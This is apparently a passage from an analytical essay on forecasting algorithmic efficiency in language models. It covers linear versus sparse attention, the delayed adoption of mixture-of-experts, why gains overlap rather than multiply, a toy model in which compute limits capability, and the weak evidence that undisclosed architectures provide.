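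*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear attention's speed advantage begins at about 8,000 tokens. MiniMax had put the theoretical crossover at a few thousand tokens. The paper describes recent frontier uses as hybrids that combine linear layers with ordinary or sliding-window attention.

We can therefore be fairly confident that more long-context models will use linear attention in some layers, but it is doubtful that linear attention will replace ordinary attention altogether. Developers could still choose sparse attention, which DeepSeek and Meituan also use, for most of these models instead. A matched comparison at several model sizes, run on texts of more than 100,000 tokens by a company that sells neither design, would change this forecast more than another flagship model would.

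### What slow adoption does to a forecast

An improvement can show up in an efficiency trend years after its discovery. Google had measured a several-fold saving from experts by 2021, but most open flagships adopted them in 2025, so anyone tracking those models would have recorded the gain as 2025 progress. If experts double efficiency, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, adopting them provides about 11 months of progress at the historical rate they estimate, or eight months at the faster rate they cite from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The trend could therefore continue for a while without slowing even if researchers stopped finding new ideas, as long as developers were still adopting old ones.

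A forecaster can look for such unused gains, but shouldn't add up the published numbers. Most of the changes that Narang and Zhao tested brought no improvement in a new setting, and the gains from the useful ones overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined improvements they had measured separately, efficiency rose 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

Some gains also have to wait for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model in which capability C depends on the quality of algorithms, A, and training compute, T:

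C = min(A, T) × T

If algorithms (A) are at 100 and compute (T) is at 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, while raising T to 100 lifts capability to 10,000. If capability worked this way, a limit on compute would also limit the benefit of better algorithms. But the paper offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up, and they might have found other methods with fixed budgets.

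Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a series of ever larger sparse transformers gains about 63% in efficiency a year relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to dense transformers, because its advantage over them stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% is assuming that developers will keep increasing compute, not that they will keep finding better designs.

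Public evidence can also lag behind private use, as it did with GPT-4 if the reports about that model are right. An observer in early 2023 would have seen no leading company confirm that it used the design, and might have taken that as evidence against it. A lack of known users is informative when developers publish their architectures, as Meta did, but it is very weak evidence when they keep them secret.
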